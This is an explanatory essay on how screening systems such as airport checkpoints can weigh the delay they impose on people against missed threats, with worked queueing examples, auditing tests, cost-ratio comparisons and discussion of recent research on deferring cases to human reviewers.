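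The riskiest 6% of stops would have recovered half the weapons, and the riskiest 58% would have recovered 90%. The other 42% produced only a tenth of the weapons, so the top 6% yielded about 35 times as many weapons per stop. Most of the weapons were knives. The low-yield stops might still have been worthwhile if they deterred people from carrying weapons, but the figures show which stops police would need to justify on those grounds.

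Police officers don't record a probability before each stop, so researchers have to reconstruct it. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016), Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel use a *threshold test* that estimates the thresholds and the spread of risk together. They applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that the ordinary outcome test can mislead in practice as well as in theory. An automated system that logs a score for everyone is easier to audit, because the auditor can select the people just above the threshold.

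When threats are very rare, the auditor needs many inspections to estimate their rate. If inspectors find no carriers among *n* people, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 240,000 would take about 720,000 inspections of people just above the threshold. A lane that inspects 15 people an hour for 12 hours a day handles about 66,000 a year. If a tenth of those people are just above the threshold, one lane would need about 110 years, but an agency with 300 lanes could pool its records and finish in under five months.

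These records cover only people the system stopped. That is enough to show that the threshold is too low, but showing that it is too high would take the random checks described earlier. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) explains that estimating everyone's true risk requires outcomes from a representative sample that past decisions haven't distorted.

### Whether stops fall as the line grows

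A screening system that counts delay should stop fewer borderline people when the line is long. In the running example, one more false alarm costs $12 at 10 flags an hour, $42 at 15 and $1,002 at 19. Someone with a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a carrier is worth stopping at 10 or 15 flags an hour, but not at 19. A system that stops this person however long the line is gives no weight to changes in delay.

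For each person, the auditor needs the score, the decision, the time, the number of people already waiting for inspection, and the number of inspectors on duty. The test compares people with nearly the same score who arrived when the line was short and when it was long. Three precautions matter:

- The auditor should use the share of people stopped, because stops per hour rise with the crowd even under a fixed threshold.
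- The length of the line has to come from just before the person arrived. Otherwise a burst of alarms, which itself lengthens the line, could make it seem that the system stops more people when the line is long.
- Comparing similar scores matters because the people who travel at 7 a.m. may carry different things from those who travel at noon.

The best comparisons come from events that lengthen the line for reasons unrelated to who is arriving, such as an inspector calling in sick. The staff shortage at US airports in March 2026 was a large event of this kind, and TSA could check whether its officers searched a smaller share of similar bags that month than in January.

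Even a screener that gives delay no weight will stop a smaller share of people as the crowd grows, if it stops as many as its inspectors can handle. It can be distinguished from a screener that counts delay when inspectors still have spare capacity. Between 10 and 15 flags an hour, the lane in the running example is busy at most 75% of the time, but the delay added by another false alarm more than triples. A screener that counts delay should already be stopping fewer borderline people at that point, while one that only fills its capacity need not.

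A screener that takes delay into account may still keep its threshold fixed as the line grows, so that attackers can't exploit busy periods, and add inspectors instead. Inspectors may also shorten their searches when people are waiting. The auditor should therefore check staffing and inspection times along with the threshold. If none of the three changes with the length of the line, the screener is probably ignoring delay. A weak response is harder to interpret, because participants in the laboratory experiments described earlier adjusted too little even though congestion left them worse off.

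### What the records leave out

To measure the burden on screened people, an auditor needs the times at which each person joined the line, began the inspection and left. Many systems record only some of these times. The EU's border database, for example, does not record when a traveller joined the line.

Head counts can supply a missing figure for the time people spend at inspection. The average number of people present multiplied by the hours of operation gives the total person-hours. If a camera counts an average of 3 people at the inspection point over a 12-hour day, they spent 36 person-hours there, worth $1,800 at $50 an hour. In the running example, the day's 180 inspections cost the screener $360 in staff time. A budget that lists only the $360 omits five-sixths of the combined $2,160 cost. The head count also leaves out people who gave up and left, and the extra time that others allowed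 in case the line was long.

Totals can also hide *repeat stops*, where the system keeps flagging the same harmless person. Suppose 100,000 people each pass through 20 times a year, and the system stops them on 1% of visits. If the stops fell at random, about 100 people would be stopped three or more times. If the auditor finds 2,000, the system is probably reacting to something inspectors have already checked, such as a medical implant or a common name. To make this comparison, the screener must link each person's visits, which reduces their privacy.

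The time people lose to paperwork should be calculated in a similar way. In its 2025 check on child benefit claimants who seemed to have moved abroad, HMRC cleared 8,829 people after an enquiry. If each spent three hours on forms, letters and phone calls, which is a guess, they lost about 26,000 hours in total, roughly the annual work of 15 full-time staff.

A system can record delay without giving it any weight. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models notice this kind of gap. In one case, a model had to decide whether a student at risk of dropping out should get academic support. The researchers replaced the cost of giving unnecessary support with a sentence saying that the support takes about 45 minutes. The right response was to give a probability, name the missing cost and decline to decide, because a duration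 without a cost doesn't determine a decision threshold.

Human auditors can check whether a screener's specification gives delay any weight. If it lists an inspection time of 3 minutes but sets no penalty or limit for that delay, delay can't have affected the threshold. If it does include a penalty, the auditor should ask for an example of a decision that the penalty changed.

### Using error rates to demand disclosure

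Most of these tests need data that only the screener has. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2026) propose a way to get it. They treat public agencies, and private firms that make important decisions about people, as agents of the public. Such an agent may work too hard to avoid errors it will be blamed for and not hard enough to avoid others, as the screener does in the incentive model described earlier.

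Cofone and Strandburg would require these organisations to publish an *error profile*, the rates of each kind of error. (They label errors from the screened person's side, so their "false negative" is a harmless person whom the system stops.) If both rates are low, an imbalance matters little. If both are high, the system needs justification anyway. Between these extremes, the organisation would have to explain any marked imbalance, and if its explanation were poor, regulators could demand more information, such as the training data or the system's objective. Cofone and Strandburg accept that some imbalances are right. Criminal courts, for instance, would rather free ten guilty people than punish one innocent person.

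This trigger needs some changes for security screening. The checkpoint detector misses 5% of carriers and stops 5% of harmless people, so its two error rates are equal, yet it raises 100,000 false alarms for every carrier it misses. Error rates also don't measure waiting time, which can grow fivefold with a larger crowd while the false-alarm rate stays the same. An error profile for a checkpoint should therefore include the number of people stopped and the person-hours they lose.

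A high share of false alarms does not by itself show that delay has been given no weight. Cofone and Strandburg cite PredPol, a crime-prediction program with a reported 99.4% to 99.9% false positives, and argue that police complain when it misses a crime but not when it wrongly flags one. But at the checkpoint, 99.98% of alarms are false, and stopping all those people is still worth the delay.

Cofone and Strandburg argue that error rates don't show people how to change a decision. They are replying to screeners, who often object that disclosure would help people game the system. An attacker who learns that 5% of harmless people set off an alarm still doesn't know how to avoid setting it off. A screener can give more revealing details to an oversight body without making them public.

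They find the objection more plausible when a system misses few threats but raises many false alarms, as security systems usually do. The low number of misses suggests that the screener has tried to prevent the errors that gaming would cause. But harmless people also have the most to gain from disclosure under such a system, because they could learn how to avoid a mistaken stop, for example by packing a laptop differently.

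Publishing miss rates for each type of weapon and each lane would show an attacker which weapon to bring and which lane to use. False-alarm rates and waiting times carry much less risk, partly because anyone at the checkpoint can already see the line. A screener could therefore publish these hour by hour and give the detailed miss rates only to its auditors.

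## How to write the delay into the objective

An objective that counts delay adds up three costs for each hour the checkpoint is open: the harm from missed threats, the staff time spent on inspections, and the time people lose at the inspection point. If the system flags λ people an hour, the total is

$$\text{total cost per hour} = M \times T(\lambda) + k\lambda + v \times L(\lambda)$$

*T* is the number of threats that get through per hour. *L* is the average number of people at the inspection point, which equals the person-hours they spend there per hour of operation. In the running example, a miss costs *M* = $10 million, an inspection costs *k* = $2 in staff time, and an hour of anyone's time is worth *v* = $50.

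The screener can find the best flag rate without knowing *T*. If it stops people in order of suspicion, raising the flag rate slightly means stopping the most suspicious person it now lets through. If that person has a probability *p* of being a threat, the stop averts an expected loss of *p* × *M*. It costs *k* in staff time and adds μ/(μ − λ)² hours to the total time people spend at the lane, where μ is the number of people the lane can handle per hour. At the best flag rate, the benefit of the last stop equals its cost:

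$$pM = k + \frac{v\mu}{(\mu-\lambda)^2}$$

As the flag rate rises, the left side falls because the next person flagged is less suspicious, and the right side rises because the line is longer. The two sides can therefore be equal at only one flag rate.

The formula assumes that inspectors find every threat they inspect. If they find only half, each stop averts half as much, and the left side becomes *pM*/2. If the inspection line backs up into the main checkpoint, *L* should also include the people held up there.

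### Solving the running example

The screener also needs the number of people the system would stop at each threshold. Assume it flags 19 people an hour at a threshold of 1 in 5 million, 15 at 1 in 830,000, and 12 at 1 in 240,000. The lane can still handle 20 an hour.

At 15 stops an hour, the last stop averts $12 of expected loss and costs $42, so the system is stopping too many people. At 12 an hour, the last stop averts about $42 and costs about $18, so it is stopping too few. If *p* falls by a constant percentage with each extra flag between these points, the best rate is about 13.3 stops an hour, with a threshold of about 1 in 410,000.

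| Flag rate (per hour) | Expected loss averted by the last stop | Full cost of the last stop | Average visit | Total cost above the minimum, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $42 | $18 | 7.5 minutes | $15 |
| 13.3 | $24 | $24 | 9 minutes | $0 |
| 15 | $12 | $42 | 12 minutes | $24 |
| 19 | $2 | $1,002 | 60 minutes | $810 |

The last column shows that stopping slightly too many people can be far worse than stopping slightly too few. If the figures are uncertain, the screener should therefore lean toward the lower flag rate.

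The cost of a false alarm changes with the flag rate, so calculating it once isn't enough to set the threshold. At 15 flags an hour, a false alarm costs $42, which gives a threshold of 1 in 240,000. That threshold lowers the rate to 12, where a false alarm costs only $18, and the threshold based on $18 brings the rate back up to about 14. If the screener keeps recalculating, the swings shrink and the rate settles near 13.3. If delay rose more steeply with the flag rate, the swings could grow instead, so it is safer to solve the equation directly or move the threshold in small steps.

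Staffing belongs in the same calculation. At $2 per 3-minute inspection, an inspector earns $40 an hour. At 15 flags an hour, adding a second inspector to the same line would cut the average visit from 12 minutes to about 3.5 and save people about $106 of time per hour. After wages, the gain is $66, compared with $24 from raising the threshold. With two inspectors, the best flag rate rises to about 16 an hour, because each stop delays other people much less. In this example, the screener can both catch more threats and shorten the wait if it pays for the second inspector.

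### A price or a limit

The $50 in the objective is the price of an hour of delay. The airport studies described earlier valued an hour of a traveller's time at anywhere from $17 to $343. The best flag rate changes little with this price, because delay rises so steeply as more people are flagged. In the example, the best rate is about 14.2 at $25 an hour and about 12 at $122.

The alternative is a limit on waiting time, which is easier to explain to the public and to write into a contract, but still implies a price on time. If the average visit may not exceed 10 minutes, the lane can take at most 14 people an hour. The last of them carries an expected loss of about $18. Stopping there is right only if an hour of people's time is worth about $29, which is the *shadow price of delay*.

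| Limit on the average visit | Highest flag rate (per hour) | Implied value of an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 12 | $127 |
| 10 minutes | 14 | $29 |
| 12 minutes | 15 | $13 |
| 20 minutes | 17 | About $1 |
| 60 minutes | 19 | $0 |

A generous limit on delay can have almost no effect. For example, a screener required to keep the average visit under an hour could give no weight to people's time and still meet the limit.

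The shadow price also changes with the size of the crowd. Suppose the crowd doubles, with the same mix of people, and *p* keeps rising at the same rate among the more suspicious ones. Under the 10-minute limit, the system can still flag only 14 people an hour, so it has to release people with risks of up to about 1 in 30,000. Stopping one more person at that risk would avert an expected loss of $330 and cost only $30, so the limit implies that an hour is worth about $590. If the crowd halves instead, a screener that counts only staff time would flag about 9.5 people an hour, the average visit would last under 6 minutes, and the limit would have no effect. The same limit implies that an hour is worth nothing on a quiet day, $29 on an ordinary one and $590 on a busy one.

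With a price of $50, the system would flag about 17.5 people an hour when the crowd doubled, and the average visit would grow to 24 minutes. This is better if every hour of waiting does the same harm, but worse if long waits do disproportionate harm, for example by making people miss flights. In the simple queue, 5% of people spend more than three times the average at the inspection point, or over 72 minutes here. A limit on the average has the same weakness, so a limit meant to protect individuals should apply to the longest waits.

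A limit on waiting time can also conflict with a rule about detection. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) modelled a system that decides each case automatically or sends it to human experts. They assumed a safety rule that requires human review of every case above a certain risk. If such cases arrive faster on average than the experts can review them, no policy can both follow the rule and keep the backlog finite. A regulator that sets both a maximum wait and a minimum standard of checking therefore has to make sure the screener has enough staff to meet them.

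Finally, a screener may meet a waiting-time limit because people give up. Pala and Zhuang (2017), in *Security Screening Queues with Impatient Applicants*, studied this problem using an online survey about applying for US visas. In their model, authorities may do better if they plan for applicants who abandon the process. A screener with a waiting-time limit should at least count the people who leave and record what they lost, because otherwise it will be rewarded for driving them away.

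For most checkpoints, it would be reasonable to use a penalty on delay for everyday decisions and a limit on very long waits as a backstop, with extra staff as the normal response when waits approach the limit. The European border rules have such a backstop, which lets guards skip steps when waits become "excessive", but they don't define "excessive" with a number.

### Congestion tolls

Adding a penalty for delay to a formula won't change a screener's behaviour if the screener has no reason to minimize that formula. One way to give it a reason may be to charge it for the delay it causes others, as congestion tolls do with drivers.

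In *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls*, Naor (1969) considered customers who arrive at a single server, see how many people are there, and decide whether to join. All customers value the service equally and place the same value on an hour of their time. A customer joins if the service is worth at least as much as the time they expect to lose.

For example, suppose a service is worth $25, an hour of time is worth $50, and 20 customers arrive an hour at a server that can handle 20 an hour. A customer who finds nine people there expects to spend half an hour, worth $25, and so joins. The line can therefore reach ten people. But Naor's formula shows that the customers' total gain would be largest if nobody joined once four people were there. The total would then be $300 an hour, compared with about $205 when everyone decides for themselves.

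A toll of between $12.50 and $15 achieves this because customers who find four people present no longer think joining is worthwhile. The $300 total includes the toll revenue, since somebody can spend it. Turning people away once four are present works equally well. But a toll collector that wants to maximize revenue will charge $20. Customers then stop joining once two people are present, and the total gain falls to about $283. Whoever sets the toll should therefore not depend on the revenue.

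Naor's toll works only if customers can choose not to join the line. At a checkpoint, the screener determines who joins the inspection line, so the screener's objective should include the toll.

### Making the screener pay

A government or an airport could charge the screener $50 for every hour a person spends at the inspection point. The bill would be $150 an hour at 15 flags an hour and about $99 at 13.3. If the screener also bears the full cost of misses, the flag rate that is best for the screener will minimize total cost.

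Compensating the stopped people can have the same effect. If the screener pays everyone in the line for the time they lost, the payments add up to the whole cost of the delay, and one more stop raises the total by the cost of the delay it adds. The screener doesn't have to work out how much delay each person caused to others.

The payment has to depend on how long each person waited. If the screener instead pays a flat $10 per stop, the average value of the time lost at 15 flags an hour, it will treat a false alarm as costing $12 and keep flagging 15 people an hour. The total paid is correct at that rate, but the flat payment gives the screener no reason to account for the $30 of delay each extra stop causes others.

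If delayed people are paid directly, someone whose time is worth less than the payment might try to set off an alarm. A charge paid into a public fund avoids this. But if the screener is a government agency, the treasury may raise the agency's budget to cover the charge, leaving managers little reason to reduce delay. Linking the charge to something managers care about, such as the money available for new equipment, could work better.

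The charge should also depend on how much of the harm from a miss the screener bears. A screener that bears only a tenth of that harm but pays for all of the delay will stop far too few people. In the running example, it should pay only about 2% of the cost of delay, because its $2 staff cost is already most of the cost it should weigh against a miss. Charges are therefore hard to set for rare catastrophes, where nobody knows how much blame the screener expects. For those threats, it is probably better for a regulator to set the threshold and staffing from the full objective and pay the screener to implement them.

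Under a *delay budget*, the regulator allows the screener a fixed number of person-hours of waiting, so no money has to change hands. In the example, 24 person-hours for a 12-hour day would hold the average flag rate near 13.3. Unlike a limit that applies at every moment, the budget lets the screener use more of its hours when the crowd is riskier. If the budget runs out, the screener must either exceed it or wave everybody through, so the regulator should let the screener buy extra hours at a set price.

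*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) proposes a similar combination for institutions such as patent offices and scientific journals, which AI-written submissions could overwhelm. The institution estimates each submission's review time from countable features, such as pages and claims, and caps the total it accepts. Submitters can exceed the cap only through a route that burdens them, such as a long wait tied to their identity.

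Naito also calculates that if the work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years. In simulations with assumed growth rates, the proposed design postponed overload by a median of three years more than hiring and training alone. This advantage disappeared in most runs if the design's effect on submissions faded within about six years. The design puts the burden on people who choose to submit, as in Naor's model, so it would suit a border or an airport much less well.

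### Comparing systems when people dispute the cost ratio

Doctors also disagree about how many unnecessary biopsies are worth accepting to find one more cancer. In 2006, Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced *decision-curve analysis*, which compares tests without first settling that question. For a group of *n* people, the *net benefit* of a test at a threshold *t* is

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true alarms}}{n} - \frac{\text{false alarms}}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

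The fraction *t*/(1 − *t*) equals the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss, so the formula converts false alarms into an equivalent number of missed threats. The analyst plots the net benefit as a curve over the range of thresholds that reasonable people might choose, and compares it with the curves for stopping everybody and stopping nobody. Stopping nobody always has a net benefit of zero.

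The table applies this to the checkpoint detector from the first section, at its three sensitivity settings. Ten people in every million carry a weapon. Each entry is the number of carriers caught per million people, minus the deduction for false alarms.

| Setting | Miss is 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm | 240,000 times | 830,000 times | 5 million times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects 95% | 9.00 | 9.29 | 9.44 | 9.49 |
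| Detects 99% | 8.22 | 9.20 | 9.70 | 9.87 |
| Detects 99.9% | 5.78 | 8.24 | 9.48 | 9.91 |
| Stops everybody | 0.00 | 5.83 | 8.80 | 9.80 |

Among these options, the 95% setting is best for any ratio between about 5,300 and 295,000, and the 99% setting is best from there to about 2.8 million. Two people who put the ratio at 20,000 and 200,000 can therefore agree on the 95% setting. If their figures are 200,000 and 400,000, they will prefer different settings, but they only need to decide whether the ratio is above or below 295,000.

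A similar calculation can help when the cost of human review is in dispute. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) derives the highest cost per review at which sending uncertain cases to a person is still worthwhile. This limit equals the saving from fewer errors divided by the share of cases sent for review.

Both methods treat the cost of a false alarm or a review as constant, which is reasonable for a biopsy but not for a queue. If 300 people an hour pass through the checkpoint, the 95% setting flags 15 of them and the 99% setting flags about 50. A one-inspector lane that handles 20 an hour can't keep up with the 99% setting, but a three-inspector lane can, with an average visit of about 7.5 minutes. Each additional false alarm then costs about $7, including the two extra inspectors' wages. That makes a miss about 1.4 million times as bad as a false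 alarm, so the 99% setting is the better choice. An analyst who used the $42 cost from the one-inspector lane would have picked the 95% setting.

A decision curve for screening should therefore compare combinations of detector, threshold and staffing. For each combination, the analyst can estimate the total hours lost with a queueing model, then plot net benefit against the value of an hour. People who disagree about the value of time could then see whether their disagreement affects the choice.

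### Thresholds that respond to the queue

The solution above sets one threshold for average conditions. A screener could do better by raising the threshold when the line is long. Several groups worked on such rules in 2026, mainly for AI systems that pass difficult cases to human experts.

In Wang and Rachev's model, the system should send a case for review if the expected cost of leaving it to the software is at least the review fee plus the future cost of adding one more case to the line. They prove that this future cost never falls as the backlog grows, so the best threshold for review never falls either. The result extends research dating back to the 1960s on admitting customers to queues.

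They also consider what to do when the software becomes less reliable. More cases then deserve review, but the line will also get longer. They prove that the system should lower its threshold if the added harm from errors is greater than the added harm from congestion. This partly answers Bartolucci and Vivo's worry that reviewers will check less just when more of the work contains errors.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds the problem of learning. The system starts without knowing how accurate the AI model is at each level of confidence, and it learns this only from cases it sends to an expert, after the expert has finished with them. A checkpoint has the same problem because it learns nothing about the people it lets through.

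Their algorithm deliberately underestimates the AI model's accuracy until it has enough evidence, so it keeps sending some cases for review at every confidence level where that accuracy is still uncertain. If it used its current estimates instead, a few correct answers could lead it to stop checking, and an estimate that was too high would never be corrected. They proved that the extra loss from learning grows slowly, at worst roughly with the square root of the number of cases, and that no algorithm can do much better.

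In simulations, the benefit of these rules was more mixed. Saketos and colleagues used real answers from small AI models to mathematics and medical exam questions, with a simulated expert. On the medical questions, the models' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Even when all 20 of a model's attempts at a question agreed, the answer was right only 68% to 79% of the time. A rule that responded to the queue but treated the confidence scores as accurate had 20 to 65 times the excess cost of their best learning rule. On the mathematics questions, where confidence was more informative, the simple rule did about as well as their main algorithm. For a screener, this suggests calibrating the scores before making the threshold respond to the queue.

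Wang and Rachev report that their best policy cost 55% less than a fixed threshold in a simulation of content moderation, but this figure is unreliable. They give the reviewers' capacity as 7.5 tasks a minute, but five reviewers who each handle 1.2 tasks a minute can handle only 6. The fixed threshold also sent almost nothing to the reviewers, who had an average of only 0.22 tasks between them. A rough calculation from the study's cost formulas gives a cost of about 24 a minute for a fixed threshold that sends the riskiest 40% of tasks for review, which is lower than the 26 reported for the best policy.

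In the Brazilian payment simulation by Zeimarani and colleagues, described earlier, the queue-aware rule caught up with the fixed one once the bank had lost half its analysts. But only the fixed rule could refuse payments without review, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of responding to the queue.

None of these studies tested a threshold on a working inspection line. A field test would be fairly simple. An airport could randomly assign each day either a fixed threshold or one that rises as the queue grows, with the same number of inspectors on both kinds of day. Differences in waiting time would show up within weeks. Differences in missed weapons would take far too long to measure, so the airport would need to run covert tests on both kinds of day.

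### When nobody knows the cost of a miss

Any threshold officials choose already implies a figure for a missed weapon, as the section on auditing showed. They may object that they can't set such a figure, let alone one for a destroyed aircraft, but leaving the figure unstated only makes it harder to criticise.

The dollar figure for a miss also affects the best flag rate less than one might expect, because the cost of delay rises steeply as the lane fills up. In the running example, doubling the cost of a miss to $20 million raises the best rate only from 13.3 flags an hour to about 14.3. At $100 million the best rate is about 16.2, with an average visit of 16 minutes. Flagging 19 people an hour with a single inspector would be justified only if a miss cost about $5 billion, 500 times the original figure, so officials whose estimates differ by a factor of ten can still agree that 19 is too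 many.

This reassurance applies only while the number of inspectors is fixed. If a miss costs $100 million, the screener should probably hire more inspectors and stop more people. Not knowing the cost of a miss then means not knowing how much to budget, a kind of uncertainty officials are used to handling.

### Attackers who wait for a busy hour

A more serious objection is that attackers could exploit a threshold that rises as the line gets longer by arriving at the busiest time. They could also send accomplices with harmless items that set off alarms and lengthen the line.

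Wang and Zhuang (2011), in *Balancing congestion and security in the presence of strategic applicants*, modeled screening as a queue in which potential attackers and ordinary applicants both observe the screening policy before deciding whether to apply. Closer screening reduces the risk of an attack, but the delays it causes can also discourage ordinary applicants, whom the screener wants to admit.

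Song and Zhuang (2015), in *Two-stage security screening strategies in the face of strategic applicants*, extended the model to two rounds of checks and worked out when an attacker gives up. If getting through is worth *r* to the attacker and getting caught costs them *c*, they stay away once their chance of being caught reaches

$$\frac{r}{r+c}$$

If an attacker would gain as much by getting through as they would lose by being caught, they stay away once the chance of being caught reaches 50%. Screening beyond that point deters no more attackers of this kind and only adds delay. In the model's numerical example, ordinary applications recover once the attackers drop out, because the line gets shorter. But that example has one potential attacker for every 12 ordinary applicants, and at a real checkpoint attackers are far too rare for their absence to shorten the line.

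Both models keep screening rates fixed regardless of the length of the line, so neither directly addresses the objection. But the deterrence condition suggests a safeguard. Suppose a checkpoint catches 70% of attackers in quiet hours and 40% in busy ones. Even if the average is above 50%, an attacker who can choose when to arrive faces only a 40% chance of being caught and isn't deterred. The screener should therefore set a minimum chance of detection and never relax its checks below it, however long the line is.

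The screener would calculate the highest threshold that keeps detection above the minimum and never exceed that threshold. At that threshold, the screener has to add inspectors or let people wait. An attacker's accomplices could then make the line longer by setting off false alarms, but they couldn't push detection below the minimum. A small share of random inspections, at the same rate in busy and quiet hours, would make an attacker less confident of getting through.

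The minimum should be based on covert tests, because attackers may be able to lower their own scores. If an attacker can look just like an ordinary traveller, raising the threshold for everyone barely changes the attacker's chance of being caught, which comes mostly from random inspections.

### People whom the system stops repeatedly

The objective adds up everyone's lost time, so 10 hours lost by one person counts the same as 6 minutes lost by each of 100 people. In the earlier example, 100,000 people each make 20 trips a year and are stopped on 1% of trips. If each stop takes 12 minutes, they lose an average of 2.4 minutes a year. But if 500 of them have medical implants that set off the alarm on every trip, those 500 account for half of all stops and each lose 4 hours a year. The average is the same as it would be if the stops were random.

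One remedy is to count a person's delay more heavily after each mistaken stop. At 13.3 flags an hour, the $24 cost of a false alarm consists of $2 for staff, about $7.50 for the stopped person's own time and about $15 for the delay to others. If the system valued a person's own time at five times the usual rate after several mistaken stops, another false alarm for that person would cost about $54. The system would then stop them only if their risk was above about 1 in 185,000, compared with 1 in 410,000 for other people.

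An attacker could exploit this by getting stopped several times with nothing to hide and then benefiting from the higher threshold. The higher threshold also does little for people whose scores are far above it. Dealing with the cause of the alarm is safer. Once an inspector has confirmed an implant, the system should discount a signal from that part of the body and keep the normal threshold for everything else. If the person then faced only random checks on 2% of trips, they would be stopped about once every two and a half years instead of 20 times a year.

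The screener could also set a firm limit, for example by requiring a supervisor to investigate after three mistaken stops in a year. Counting these stops requires linking a person's visits, but the screener could make this optional by offering people a card that records the confirmed causes of their stops. Programmes like PreCheck already give some frequent travellers lighter screening, but people have to apply, and the background check is unrelated to why the scanner keeps stopping them.

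The value of time could introduce a related unfairness. In one of the airport studies, business travellers would pay about twice as much as other travellers to save an hour. If the system used each person's own figure, it would stop poorer people on weaker evidence because their time would count for less. Using one value for everybody avoids this and loses little accuracy, because the value has only a small effect on the best flag rate.
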